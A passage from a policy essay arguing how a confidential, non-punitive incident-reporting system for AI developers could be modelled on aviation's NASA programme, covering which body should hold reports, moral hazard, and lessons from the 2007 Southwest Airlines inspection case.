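NASA suited the role in aviation because it understood flying and had no power over pilots. Britain's AI Security Institute comes closest because it has technical staff and can't punish developers, but it needs the companies' goodwill, and a minister can change its remit by letter. Developers could not count on the American center to keep secrets, because it is close to the White House, or to share lessons, because it has stopped publishing. Developers might trust a nonprofit such as METR more, but it would have to protect a collection of methods for getting around safeguards. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security near misses of its own: a stolen access key and an unsuccessful attempt to reach internal data through a system METR had exposed by mistake.

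The best holder of these reports would probably be a technical body with no power to punish and a duty of confidentiality set by statute, not by a minister's promise. Removing names would not be enough. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots in America, so a detailed report would often identify its source. The law would have to limit how regulators and courts could use a report even when everyone could guess who wrote it.

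### Does protection make people careless?

Critics of such systems can reasonably object that people take less care when the penalties for mistakes are lower. Suppose a mistake brings a penalty of 100 units and the employer has a 10 percent chance of discovering it. The expected penalty is 10, so a check that takes 5 units of effort and prevents the mistake is worthwhile. If reporting the mistake reduces the penalty to 2, people will report it, but they no longer have a selfish reason to make the check.

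Pilots also have reason to be careful because their mistakes can endanger their own lives. AI researchers seldom face a comparable danger, so copying aviation's waiver exactly would probably be too generous. The waiver's limits are more useful to copy, since it covers only inadvertent errors that people report promptly, and someone who makes a second error within five years can lose the protection. A reporting system for AI could also protect the engineer who reports a mistake while requiring the company to pay for repairs and compensate anyone it harmed, so that the company still has a reason to prevent mistakes.

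Protection for companies needs stricter supervision, as Southwest Airlines showed. The FAA waives fines for airlines that voluntarily disclose violations, provided they stop the violation at once. In March 2007 Southwest disclosed that it had missed inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 planes, but it kept flying them for more than a week, and an FAA supervisor knowingly let it. Southwest later found cracks in six of the planes. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million. Missing the inspections may have been an honest mistake, but continuing to fly the planes was not. The FAA was also too friendly with the airline to enforce the waiver's conditions.

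A deadline helps to separate honest error from concealment, but someone has to decide when it starts. Aviation's 10-day deadline starts when a person becomes aware of the violation or should have become aware of it (NASA, 2021). Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have kept its protection for the breach of Hugging Face, which it disclosed promptly, but would probably have lost it for the May warnings, which it did not disclose until August. If the company argued that nobody in charge had understood those warnings, a reviewer would have to decide whether they should have. In its August account, OpenAI comes close to conceding that they should have.
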